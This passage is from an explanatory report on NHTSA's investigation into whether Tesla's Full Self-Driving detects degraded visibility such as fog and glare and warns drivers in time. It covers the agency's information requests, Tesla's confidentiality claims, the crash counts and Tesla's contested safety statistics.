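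| Alerts before the crash | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| None of any kind | The software did not detect that its view had degraded. |
| Only alerts hidden from the driver | The software detected a problem, but the car gave no warning. |
| First driver alert 1 second before impact | The warning came too late to act on. |
| Clear driver alert 20 seconds before impact | The driver had time to respond, and the case against the warning system is weaker. |

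However, the time between the last alert and the crash can understate how much warning the driver had. If a car chimed repeatedly for ten minutes, the last time one second before the crash, its driver had ten minutes' warning. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for the missing figure, the time from when the car first detected the problem to when it first alerted the driver.

NHTSA also requested monthly mileage for every model since January 2016, in total and by driving mode. With these figures, NHTSA could calculate crashes per million miles with FSD on, which it cannot do from the Standing General Order reports. It could not calculate a crash rate for fog, because it did not ask Tesla in the letter to separate foggy miles from clear ones.

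Tesla had to list every relevant change to FSD, with the reason for it and the expected and actual reduction in crashes. It also had to list changes planned for the next 120 days. A separate question covered alerts, including which software version introduced each one and which removed it. Tesla was giving employees its redesigned camera alerts at about the same time.

For each change, NHTSA asked whether Tesla intended to file a safety recall and, if not, what its technical or legal basis was for declining. Tesla updates its cars so often that it could fix a dangerous fault in a routine release without telling owners the fault had existed. To answer NHTSA, Tesla had to say whether each change fixed a safety defect, which would require a recall, or only improved a system that was already reasonably safe.

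In the remaining questions, NHTSA asked Tesla for every test and study related to the alleged defect, finished or planned, and for the company's view of what caused it and what safety risk it posed. Tesla faced fines of up to about $136 million if it failed to answer fully and on time.

### Tesla's answers, and a turn to robotaxis

After Tesla met ODI on November 14, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024) extended the deadline for four of the seven answers from December 18 to January 31, 2025. These answers, on crashes, tests, design changes and alerts, contained most of the evidence. NHTSA accepted that the crash data might take even longer, depending on how many incidents Tesla found. Tesla still had to submit its own assessment of the alleged defect in December, six weeks before the supporting data were due.

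After the meeting, Tesla sent NHTSA slides explaining possible changes to FSD. The slides are secret, but Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a letter dated November 22, discloses that they exist. On December 3, NHTSA asked about another crash. Tesla replied six days later and enclosed onboard video, which it also asked NHTSA to withhold from the public. NHTSA later counted this crash among the nine in the case.

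Tesla sent its first formal response on December 18. According to Tesla's letter asking NHTSA to keep the response confidential, it explained how FSD works in reduced visibility and included an assessment of one on-road incident. Tesla filed a second batch on January 31, the new deadline. In *Certificate in Support of Request for Confidentiality*, Casey Blaine (2025), Tesla's regulatory counsel, certified that the company had shared the information marked confidential only with recipients such as advisers, suppliers under nondisclosure agreements and foreign regulators.

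NHTSA broadened the investigation in May 2025, using the open case to ask about a robotaxi service that Tesla was about to launch in Austin, Texas, with technology based on FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), dated May 8, has nine questions. Most cover topics such as fleet size, remote operators and how Tesla would decide the cars were safe enough. Only the ninth is wholly about poor visibility. In it, NHTSA asks how a robotaxi would stay safe in glare, fog, dust, rain or snow, and whether it would behave differently if fog was present at the start of the ride or appeared during it.

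That distinction matters much more for a robotaxi than for a customer's car. Tesla can refuse to start a ride in fog, but a car may still run into fog on the highway. A supervised car can alert its driver, but a car with nobody at the wheel has to slow down, find a safe place to stop, or get help from a remote operator, who may be looking through the same cameras.

Tesla's answers were due on June 19, and NHTSA was reviewing them by the next day. Tesla's robotaxi service began on June 22 with a handful of cars. On July 1 ODI's director sent a follow-up email asking for a ride in Austin that month. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month*, ODI also asked about the number of cars, plans for a public launch and the use of remote operators. ODI did not say whether its staff ever took the ride. Tesla responded in meetings at the end of July.

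NHTSA was still collecting crash data on December 2, 2025, when it requested information on 22 incidents reported under the Standing General Order. Tesla replied two weeks later. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) gives the number of incidents but does not describe them, so they may not all have been crashes in poor visibility.

### Why the answers are secret

Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material in these submissions confidential, and in its 2024 letters it asked for this "in perpetuity". It relies on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Tesla argues that the material meets this test because the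 company guards it closely and NHTSA has long treated such material as confidential.

The company also claims that competitors could use its answers to improve their own vehicles and investigative methods, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. It argues that vehicle identification numbers and crash videos could reveal who was involved.

Some of this is reasonable. A rival could learn from a detailed account of how Tesla detects fog, and NHTSA can protect people's privacy by removing names and numbers. The argument for withholding the number of alerts before a crash or the car's speed at impact is weaker, because these reveal little about how the software works. Accurate safety information can also damage Tesla's brand without revealing a trade secret.

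In defect investigations, companies often ask NHTSA to withhold part of a response, and the public version may be heavily redacted, as TribLive reported in 2021. That year Tesla sought confidentiality for an entire submission in the Autopilot case. Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025) reports that it did the same with its robotaxi answers. NHTSA told Reuters that federal law restricts its ability to release what companies label as confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that the July answers have no public version because Tesla's request covers every part of them.

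NHTSA receives the unredacted material despite the claims, and it told Tesla that it does not normally accept redactions within documents. But the public cannot see how many alerts preceded each crash, what Tesla's tests found, or why the company believed its software changes did not require a recall, if that was its answer. NHTSA's later questions occasionally reveal a detail, such as the title "Radar Saves Us", which became public through the July 2026 letter that Electrek reported on.

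### Eight months become seventeen

In October 2024, Tom's Guide reported that NHTSA typically completes investigations like this in about eight months. ODI took 17 months, closing the preliminary evaluation on March 18, 2026, and upgrading the case.

Tesla's November 2024 extension explains only about six weeks of the difference. In June 2025, when the result might have been due, ODI was starting to review the robotaxi answers, and it asked about the 22 incidents almost six months later. Tesla also kept releasing new versions of FSD. Each one gave ODI more to examine and made the software in the original crashes less representative of what customers were using.

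## What NHTSA had found when it upgraded the case

ODI set out its findings in two short documents dated March 18, 2026. One closed PE24031 and the other opened EA26002, and much of the text is the same in both. Neither describes the crashes one by one.

NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. It was more cautious about FSD in general, writing only that the data "raise concerns". Electrek went further than the agency, reporting that NHTSA had found that the detection system fails to warn drivers.

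### A narrower defect and a larger fleet

NHTSA has worded the alleged defect in three ways since the case began.

| Date | What NHTSA suspected |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | FSD's engineering controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility. |
| November 2024 | FSD fails to fully detect reduced visibility or respond appropriately to it. |
| March 2026 | FSD's degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. |

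If a car warns its driver of fog early enough but keeps driving too fast and crashes, the 2024 wordings cover the crash, but the 2026 wording may not, because the detector worked and the driver was warned.

The narrower question is easier to test. Investigators can check whether a car issued an alert and how long before impact, but to judge whether it did "react appropriately", they have to decide how it should have driven in the fog. The new wording leaves out the larger question of whether a car with only cameras can see well enough in fog or glare to drive at all.

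In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", so Tesla cannot simply answer that its update fixed the problem. NHTSA did not explain why it was worried about the newer version, and it still did not know which cars had the update.

The number of vehicles under investigation rose by about a third, from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. The five models are the same, but the investigation now covers model years through 2026 instead of 2024, so most of the 793,752 added cars are newer. Their inclusion does not mean that NHTSA found the fault in them. Both totals are estimates of cars equipped with FSD, and some owners may never use it. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which cars had an active FSD subscription.

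### Nine crashes

The number of crashes in the case had grown from four to nine. Seven came from reports under the Standing General Order, and Tesla supplied the other two. None came from an owner's complaint to the agency, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that the fault is rare, because an owner who never learned that the cameras had lost their view would not know that an alert was missing.

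NHTSA joined the two failures with "and/or", so the public cannot tell in how many crashes FSD missed the glare or fog entirely and in how many it alerted the driver too late. The agency also did not say how long "immediately before" was, so it is unclear how far the alerts fell short of the several seconds a driver needs. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23, 2026 to provide the timing for each crash.

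ODI also found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is unclear whether this describes all five added crashes. The finding connects the missing warning to the collision, because FSD was not tracking the vehicle ahead and the driver had no timely warning of that. A car can pass through haze safely without an alert if it still tracks the vehicle in front.

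Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different problems for Tesla's engineers. The software could in principle treat a tracked car's sudden disappearance from the lane ahead as a sign that the view has degraded, but there is no such sign if it never detected the car.

NHTSA had earlier suspected that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was their job to intervene. In July it extended that suspicion to all nine crashes.

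### Tesla's update and six newer incidents

Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and told ODI that its updated detector, if installed, "may have affected" three of them. An earlier alert could affect a crash by lowering the impact speed without preventing it. By Tesla's analysis, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. The newer detector might also have missed those conditions, or recognized them too late to help. Nine crashes are too few to conclude that the update would help in a third of cases generally.

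Tesla began developing the update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock death and almost four months before NHTSA opened its investigation. The dates alone do not show why Tesla started then. Elsewhere in the closing document, NHTSA mentions "updates made in response to known subject crashes", but it does not say whether this update was one of them.

As part of the engineering analysis, ODI planned to examine six more recent incidents that were separate from the nine crashes. Tesla had reported all six under the Standing General Order, and NHTSA called them "potentially related". In its July letter, NHTSA still referred to nine crashes and listed the same seven report numbers as in March, so it had not publicly added any of the six by then.

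### Two injury incidents, one injury

NHTSA's summary table for the nine crashes seems to contradict itself. It lists two injury incidents but only one injury, along with one fatal incident and one death. News organizations reported this in three ways:

- KSL reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes.
- Marquette (2026), in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, reported two injuries and one death.
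- Electrek reported one death and one injury.

NHTSA most likely counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too, but counted the woman who died only as a death. In its October 2024 table, NHTSA listed one injury incident, one injury and one death for the first four crashes, and its text described the injury crash as separate from the fatal one. By March 2026 the number of injury incidents had risen to two, but the numbers of people hurt and killed had not changed. That would make sense if the second injury incident was the fatal crash.

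On that reading, Electrek's version is correct, KSL's counts the Rimrock crash twice, and the five added crashes caused no reported injuries or deaths. Those crashes strengthen the evidence that the warning system fails, but add little to the evidence of how much harm those failures cause.

### Crashes that Tesla may not have found

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told ODI that "internal data and labeling limitations" had kept it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period it asked about.

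A label here is a tag on a stored record, such as "FSD on" or "fog". Tesla collects too much data for anyone to review it all, so searches depend on the tags. If engineers started tagging glare only in 2024, a search for glare would find few earlier crashes, even if there had been many. NHTSA has not disclosed which tags were missing or for how long.

Hundreds of Tesla employees in Utah do some of this work, annotating video from cars using FSD, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026). Former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news stories or social media posts. One project dealt with sunlight on the cameras, after a video showed light from a passenger's watch blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. Labeling that follows the news would probably be uneven over time, though Reuters did not connect this practice with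 the problem Tesla described to NHTSA.

NHTSA has also narrowed its definition of a relevant crash. In its July 2026 letter, it asked only about crashes in which FSD was on within 15 seconds of impact, down from 30 seconds in 2024. The shorter period focuses on crashes in which FSD is more likely to have played a part, but it excludes a crash in which FSD disengaged 20 seconds before impact and the dazzled driver never recovered.

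### The audit of late crash reports

In August 2025 ODI opened a separate case, AQ25002, about the timing of Tesla's crash reports. The case is an audit query, which examines whether a company has obeyed the law rather than whether its cars are defective. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. The rules at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it told NHTSA it had fixed.

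One of the four original crashes in the visibility case is on the list, identified only by report number 13781-7181. The Rimrock crash is an obvious candidate because Tesla took seven months to report it. That delay would not by itself prove a violation, because the deadline runs from the day Tesla learns of a crash.

Two months later the agency sent Tesla detailed questions. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it asked for:

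- a chronology of system outages since August 2021 that may have affected reporting
- an account of faulty communication modules in cars, which may have kept some crash data from reaching the company
- confirmation that Tesla had finished searching "older data", from sources that had failed to identify crashes as intended
- an explanation of why it had not reported a crash that killed four people and that The Independent had covered in September 2025

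The third request is the most relevant to fog and glare. If Tesla had not finished that search, its files could contain crashes that neither it nor ODI had examined. The answers were due on November 21, 2025. NHTSA has published no findings since, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had closed the audit.

### What the public can see

Outsiders cannot easily look for missing crashes. NHTSA publishes the reports it receives under the Standing General Order, but Tesla has the most useful parts redacted as confidential business information. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one of these reports, about a Model Y that collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas in April 2025. It gives the Tesla's speed as 69 mph, on a highway in clear weather, but the narrative is missing, as is the answer to whether the car was operating in the conditions Tesla designed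 the system for.

The weather entry may be enough to suggest that fog contributed to a crash. It is much less useful for glare, because the sun is most dazzling when the sky is clear. Finding glare crashes would mean picking out clear-weather collisions near sunrise or sunset and guessing which way each car was facing. A sentence in the narrative might be enough to establish whether glare was involved.

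The same problem affects other Tesla crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they were stationary. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified further deaths from federal filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. As the title suggests, they could not attribute all of them to one system. Nothing public ties any of these five crashes to poor visibility.

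In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts its reports in this way (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They noted that NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether such information is confidential, and concluded that the agency could reject Tesla's confidentiality claims but does not. The senators overstate the problem when they ask why Tesla may redact "all details", since the place, speed and weather remain public. ODI receives the full reports, so the redactions hamper journalists and researchers more than the investigation.

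### Nine crashes and an unknown number of miles

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare without the number of miles driven in those conditions. NHTSA did not ask for that mileage in its July 2026 letter, and Tesla says it cannot currently break down its fleet data by weather or lighting. In principle, the company could estimate the mileage by matching each car's position and time with weather records and the angle of the sun.

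In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of FSD driving in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The table is a rough calculation that applies this average to three assumed shares of driving in poor visibility, to show how much the share matters.

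| Assumed share of FSD miles | Miles in poor visibility | Collisions expected at the average rate | How nine crashes would compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.4 million | 0.8 | About 11 times the average |
| 1% | 44 million | 8.3 | About average |
| 5% | 220 million | 42 | About a fifth of the average |

So the same nine crashes could be alarming or reassuring. The comparison is also loose, because the nine do not cover the same period as Tesla's figures and some may not have been major collisions. If another nine went uncounted because of Tesla's labels, every figure in the last column would double. Even if the count is complete, nine crashes are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 4 to 17 over the same driving (95% range, assuming crashes are independent). Human drivers also crash more in fog, so a fair test would compare FSD with people driving in the same fog,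 not with FSD on a clear day.

Besides mileage, the case lacks a figure for how often the warning system at issue works when the cameras cannot see, which is the most direct measure of such a system. Crash reports cannot provide this. Suppose FSD meets blinding glare 10,000 times and warns the driver promptly in all but ten cases, and those ten end in crashes. An investigator who studied the crashes would find a missing or late alert every time, although the detector had worked 99.9% of the time. If it had instead failed 5,000 times and attentive drivers had prevented all but ten crashes, the crash reports could look exactly the same.

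The nine crashes establish that the failure occurs on public roads, in conditions drivers commonly meet, and can be fatal. They also show a consistent pattern of late or absent alerts and, in at least some cases, a vehicle that FSD could not detect. This evidence may matter more than a failure rate, since the law requires a significant number of failures rather than a particular number per mile.

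### Tesla's safety statistics

From July 2025, Tesla executives claimed that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. The company changed its method in November and now claims about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. By "major" it mostly means a crash in which an air bag or a similar one-use safety device deployed.

Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the result misleading marketing, Carrier Management reported. The largest error was that Tesla counted its own crashes when an air bag deployed, but counted everyone else's when a tow truck removed a vehicle, which happens in many milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the ten-times calculation for Reuters using air bag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell to about three times. He cautioned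 that even this does not show that FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws. One is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have features such as automatic emergency braking.

Tesla says on its website that it chose the federal tow-away database because it is the closest match in severity to Tesla's own major collisions, since most crashes in the broader police-reported database involve only property damage. It also says that people fail to report many crashes to the police, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The point about unreported crashes is fair, but the one about severity does not answer Benedetti's objection, because the tow-away database also records which crashes involved air bags.

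Tesla's better argument is that FSD also compares well with Teslas that people drive themselves. This comparison avoids the mismatch with air bags and most of the difference in age, but it shows a smaller benefit. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) used Tesla's figures of 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the average US vehicle on highways. The FSD figure is 5.9 times the figure for the average vehicle but only 1.8 times the figure for manually driven Teslas.

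Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts even the smaller advantage, partly because of reports that FSD switches itself off when sun glare hits its cameras, which leaves it with what he calls "easy miles".

Tesla's rule for assigning crashes can add to this effect. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, and says this allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take over. But drivers can take longer than that to respond to a surprise. If FSD disengages in low sun and the car hits something eight seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out of its FSD total, although NHTSA would count it as relevant in the visibility case. Koopman also points out that a very violent crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. He concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous, and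 that it's impossible to tell which from Tesla's report.

Newer European figures have the same weaknesses. According to Thai (2026), Tesla claims 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving over 65 million kilometers in five EU countries since April. At the North American rate, that distance (about 40 million miles) would produce only seven or eight major collisions. The data also cover spring and early summer, when northern Europe has less fog and low sun than in winter. The Swedish Transport Agency has said it will "look behind headline figures" before deciding on approval, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

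No U.S. agency has publicly tested the claims. NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about them to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The FTC declined to comment. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to disclose their mileage and operating conditions, which would also help fill the gap in the visibility case. NHTSA sees the Standing General Order as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare companies' safety records.

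Better statistics would still not establish whether FSD has this defect. As Koopman notes, a car with a good overall record can need a recall because of one dangerous malfunction. If FSD halved the crash risk of manual driving on 98% of miles but quadrupled it on the 2% with glare or fog, it would still have 43% fewer crashes overall, assuming manual driving is equally risky on all miles.

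## What an engineering analysis involves and how this one is going

Figures for all FSD driving cannot show whether the warning system has a defect, so ODI has to examine that system directly. ODI upgrades a case to an engineering analysis when it decides it needs more information, testing or analysis than the preliminary evaluation produced. When NHTSA opened EA26002, it planned to assess whether FSD can detect a degraded view and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

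### What the second stage adds

Older NHTSA slides explain how the two stages differ. In a preliminary evaluation, ODI collects limited information and gives the manufacturer six weeks to answer a letter. In an engineering analysis, it can also test components, inspect vehicles, run surveys and write to other manufacturers. NHTSA's 2020 guide also lists the agency's crash investigation team and outside testing organizations as resources. ODI may use any of these methods earlier but usually saves them for the engineering analysis.

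The agency's Vehicle Research and Test Center in Ohio could measure how often the detector works, which crash reports cannot show. Engineers could drive a Tesla toward a soft dummy car many times, in artificial fog or with the sun low ahead, and record when each alert came. Even if the car gave a timely alert in all 30 runs of a test, its true failure rate in those conditions could be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

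Over-the-air updates make such a test harder. Tesla has updated the software many times since the original crashes, so ODI would probably need the company's help to test the versions those drivers were using. NHTSA has not said publicly whether it is testing any cars for this case.

ODI could also ask other manufacturers how their Level 2 systems detect fog and glare, how early they alert the driver, and which conditions prevent them from operating. NHTSA sent similar letters in the Autopilot investigation. If rival systems reliably give several seconds more warning, Tesla will find it harder to argue that the risk in its cars is reasonable. But many of those systems also use radar and work only on highways, so the comparison would be imperfect.

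A survey could find cases that owners did not think to report, by asking whether FSD has ever kept driving through dense fog without warning them.

If the evidence points to a safety defect and the manufacturer has not acted, ODI may convene a panel of NHTSA experts from several disciplines. The panel reviews the facts before ODI sends a letter requesting a recall.

### Whether a recall has to wait

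*NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) repeats Reuters' description of the engineering analysis as a required step before a recall. But under NHTSA's 2020 guide, ODI can request a recall after either a preliminary evaluation or an engineering analysis, and the older slides list a recall as a possible outcome of a preliminary evaluation.

The claim is more accurate when a manufacturer disputes the defect, because NHTSA may then have to defend its finding in court, where nine crashes without any tests would be weak evidence. Even so, most cases never reach the second stage. ODI opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021 but only four engineering analyses, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

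A manufacturer can issue a recall without waiting for either stage. Waymo filed a voluntary recall within weeks after its robotaxis passed school buses, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). Tesla could recall FSD at any time, and it must do so if it concludes that the software has a safety defect.

### The letter of July 2, 2026

ODI sent Tesla its questions three and a half months into the engineering analysis. It made 24 numbered requests, compared with seven in November 2024, and some have more than ten parts. The table groups the requests by subject and shows when each answer was due after Tesla got an extension.

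| Subject | Due August 12 | Due September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and mileage | 1, 2 | None |
| Sensors and the camera-only design | 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5 |
| The degradation detection system | 15, 17 | 16 |
| Crashes | None | 9 |
| Tests, design changes and recall plans | None | 10, 11 |
| Alerts and driver attention | 14, 18–24 | 13 |
| Public statements | 12 | None |

The first two requests will help ODI work out how many people the problem could affect. Tesla has to list every car that has ever had FSD active in the United States, with its hardware version, and report monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024.

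### Sensor limits and "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA wants Tesla to sort poor-visibility conditions into those that FSD recognizes and drives through, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognize. Tesla's answer on the last group may be the most revealing in the letter. Including ordinary sun glare would come close to conceding the alleged defect, but if Tesla lists no conditions, it will have to explain any crash in which FSD failed to detect that its view had degraded.

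If Tesla has no measurements of how far its sensors can detect objects in fog or glare, it has to explain how much worse it expects them to perform than in clear air, and why. Admitting that it never measured these limits would help NHTSA's case, because Tesla leaves drivers to judge when the fog is too thick.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla what it means by "regressions", which its internal documents often use as a measure of performance. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked before a change and works less well after it. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla's definition has changed, because a new definition can make progress look better than it is. For example, if Tesla once counted any loss of detection range in fog as a regression and now counted only losses above 5%, the number of regressions would fall even without any improvement in the software.

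In the same request, NHTSA asks for any tests in poor visibility from before or after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021. A direct comparison could show whether removing radar made FSD worse in fog or glare, and whether Tesla knew.

NHTSA's interest in that switch also explains its request about "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it "particularly relevant" to design changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title does not indicate who wrote it, when, or whether Tesla agreed with it.

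NHTSA wants the emails, meeting notes, chat messages and engineering tickets that discuss the document, along with the tests and data behind it. It has also asked Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design change affecting the alleged defect. Tesla must supply the creation date, authors and edit history of every file it submits. ODI could use these records to trace what Tesla's engineers knew and when, and whether the company acted on it.

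NHTSA can establish that a defect exists without proving that Tesla knew about it. Tesla's knowledge matters more to the timing of a recall, because it can start the five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect. If the files show that Tesla recognized a safety defect years ago, NHTSA could also pursue the company for late reporting.

Tesla's answer to the request about photon counting could directly test Musk's claim about glare, because the company must describe how much the technique reduces the problem and provide its test results.

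### The detector's mistakes

The error counts for Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker could provide a failure rate, which the crash reports lack. Each system's rate is the number of real problems it missed divided by the total number of real problems.

This figure could still mislead. Suppose Tesla tested a detector on 1,000 degraded pictures, including 20 of dust storms, and it missed ten of the dust storms and ten of the others. It would have missed 2% of all the pictures but half of the dust storms. NHTSA does not explicitly ask for separate error counts for each condition for these two systems, so ODI may have to ask again unless Tesla volunteers them.

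A count of correct detections may also not show how early the system made them. In a test that scores pictures one at a time, a detector that recognizes fog half a second before impact could count as successful. To judge whether the driver had enough warning, ODI will have to combine the error counts with the time intervals Tesla must report elsewhere in its answers.

Tesla also has to supply ten randomly chosen training examples for each condition that triggers the failsafe. Ten pictures are too few to assess a large dataset, but they may reveal an obvious problem, such as "glare" examples that show only mild reflections. A separate request covers the software's logic. Error counts alone would not show whether fixed rules override the neural network, for example by suppressing an alert until the view has been poor for several seconds.

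### Reconstructing the crashes

For each crash, NHTSA has asked for the exact time and coordinates, which ODI can use to calculate where the sun was relative to the road. It has also asked for data from the car's event recorder, logs of messages between the car's computers, and video with and without the software's annotations. By comparing the two versions of the video, investigators could check whether the software missed an obstacle that a person can see.

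Tesla has to recreate the display the driver would have seen just before impact. FSD normally draws nearby vehicles on the screen. If a stopped car was missing from the display, a driver who glanced at it had a clue that the software had not detected the car. If the car was displayed, the fault may be in how FSD decided to drive. NHTSA has also requested drawings of FSD's planned path. A path straight through the obstacle would be evidence that the software never detected it.

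Even with the window cut to 15 seconds, Tesla cannot exclude a crash just because the driver took control ten seconds before it. The request also covers crashes beyond the nine already known, so Tesla's answer could identify more.

### The driver's part

The largest group of requests is about alerts and driver attention. NHTSA wants a picture or sound recording of every alert, the score at which each one triggers, and its size, loudness and duration. It has also asked whether drivers can swipe an alert away or turn it off and, if so, why Tesla allows it. These details and Tesla's reasons for dropping the chime in 2024 could show whether a driver watching the road was likely to notice the warning.

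NHTSA then asks where drivers may put their hands and what else they may do while FSD is driving. Tesla has to explain how each permitted activity affects the driver's ability to intervene in poor visibility. A strict answer, such as hands near the wheel and no other activities, would conflict with some of Tesla's advertising, while a more permissive one would require evidence that people can still react in time.

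NHTSA has made two further requests that treat the driver monitoring system separately from the rest of the design. A car can alert a driver who looks away, but it can also keep drivers engaged in subtler ways, such as through the feel of the steering or by showing what it is about to do. NHTSA has asked what FSD does to keep drivers engaged when the monitoring system is not alerting them, as may happen when they are looking straight ahead into glare.

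Tesla also has to report how well customers understand FSD's limits in poor visibility and list every form of misuse it considered during development. That list could affect the legal case. Tesla would have difficulty arguing that driving into fog with FSD on was unforeseeable if the list includes it, and NHTSA can ask why it was left out if it doesn't.

### Fifteen public statements

NHTSA quotes 15 statements and asks the same four questions about each: whether it accurately describes what FSD was designed to do, whether it accurately describes what FSD has done in testing or on the road, whether it implies more capability or automation than the system has, and whether Tesla has corrected it or plans to.

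One statement comes from Tesla's website, ten from its X account and four from Musk's. At least four are directly relevant to the visibility investigation. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video of a car doing so. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The others are mostly about how much attention drivers need to pay while using FSD. When a driver asked whether texting was allowed with a new version, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

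These questions are difficult for Tesla to answer. If it defends the claim about whiteouts, it would struggle to blame drivers for leaving FSD on in fog, but conceding that the claim went too far would require Tesla to say whether it has corrected the claim.

The statements do less to explain the crashes. The earliest of the 14 posts dates from October 2024, based on the time of posting that X builds into the identification number in each post's address. The four original crashes happened between November 2023 and May 2024, so none of these posts could have influenced those drivers. But in May 2024 NHTSA had already objected to earlier Tesla posts, so the new list may help it show that the company carried on after a warning. The identification number also dates Tesla's statement that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" to March 29, 2026, 11 days after NHTSA upgraded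 the case.

### Will Tesla recall?

NHTSA again asks Tesla whether it intends to file a safety recall for each relevant change to FSD and, if not, why. It asked a similar question in 2021 about Autopilot updates that improved the detection of emergency vehicles, as Carrier Management (2021) reported. Tesla's list of changes must now include photon counting and a December 2024 improvement in how the cars handle blocked cameras.

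The question is harder for Tesla to answer than it was in 2024. The company must now explain why its updated detector did not require a recall, when its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. One possible explanation is that the older version was already reasonably safe and the update made it safer.

Tesla's figures for how much each change reduced crashes could also count against the company. A large reduction would be good for owners who have the update, but it would also suggest that the older software carried a risk Tesla could have removed. If the reduction was small, NHTSA would still have to ask whether the update had fixed the problem.

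### Deadlines and penalties

The original deadline for all 24 answers was August 12. On August 5, the last day NHTSA allowed for such a request, Tesla asked for more time. ODI agreed the next day and moved the deadline for eight answers to September 23. Those eight include the crash data, the "Radar Saves Us" material and Tesla's position on a recall.

In most cases, Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile material. For photon counting, it said this of the internal documents, the test results and the list of updates, but not of the technical description. NHTSA's letter required Tesla to submit whatever it already had by the original date, even with an extension. The answers still due in August included those on the sensor limits, the two detectors' error counts and the 15 statements.

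As of early December 2026, NHTSA's August 6 memo was the latest known filing in the case, and it was not publicly known whether Tesla had met either deadline. Even if it did, the public may not see the answers, because Tesla has previously sought to withhold entire responses.

Failing to answer fully and on time carries the same maximum penalties as a late crash report. The daily rate of $27,874 per violation is small for a company of Tesla's size. If NHTSA treated the whole response as one violation, a six-week delay would cost at most about $1.2 million, and Tesla would not reach the $139 million maximum for almost 14 years. NHTSA could raise the cost by counting each unanswered request separately. It also warned that failing to respond could lead to legal action seeking a court order, which may be the more serious threat.

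### How fast ODI works

ODI aims to complete a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in 365. A copy of an apparently newer NHTSA web page, *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, gives eight months for a preliminary evaluation. The next table compares the older targets with the averages DOT OIG found in a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019, and with the FSD visibility case.

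| Stage | Target | Average in the audit | FSD visibility case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 517 days |
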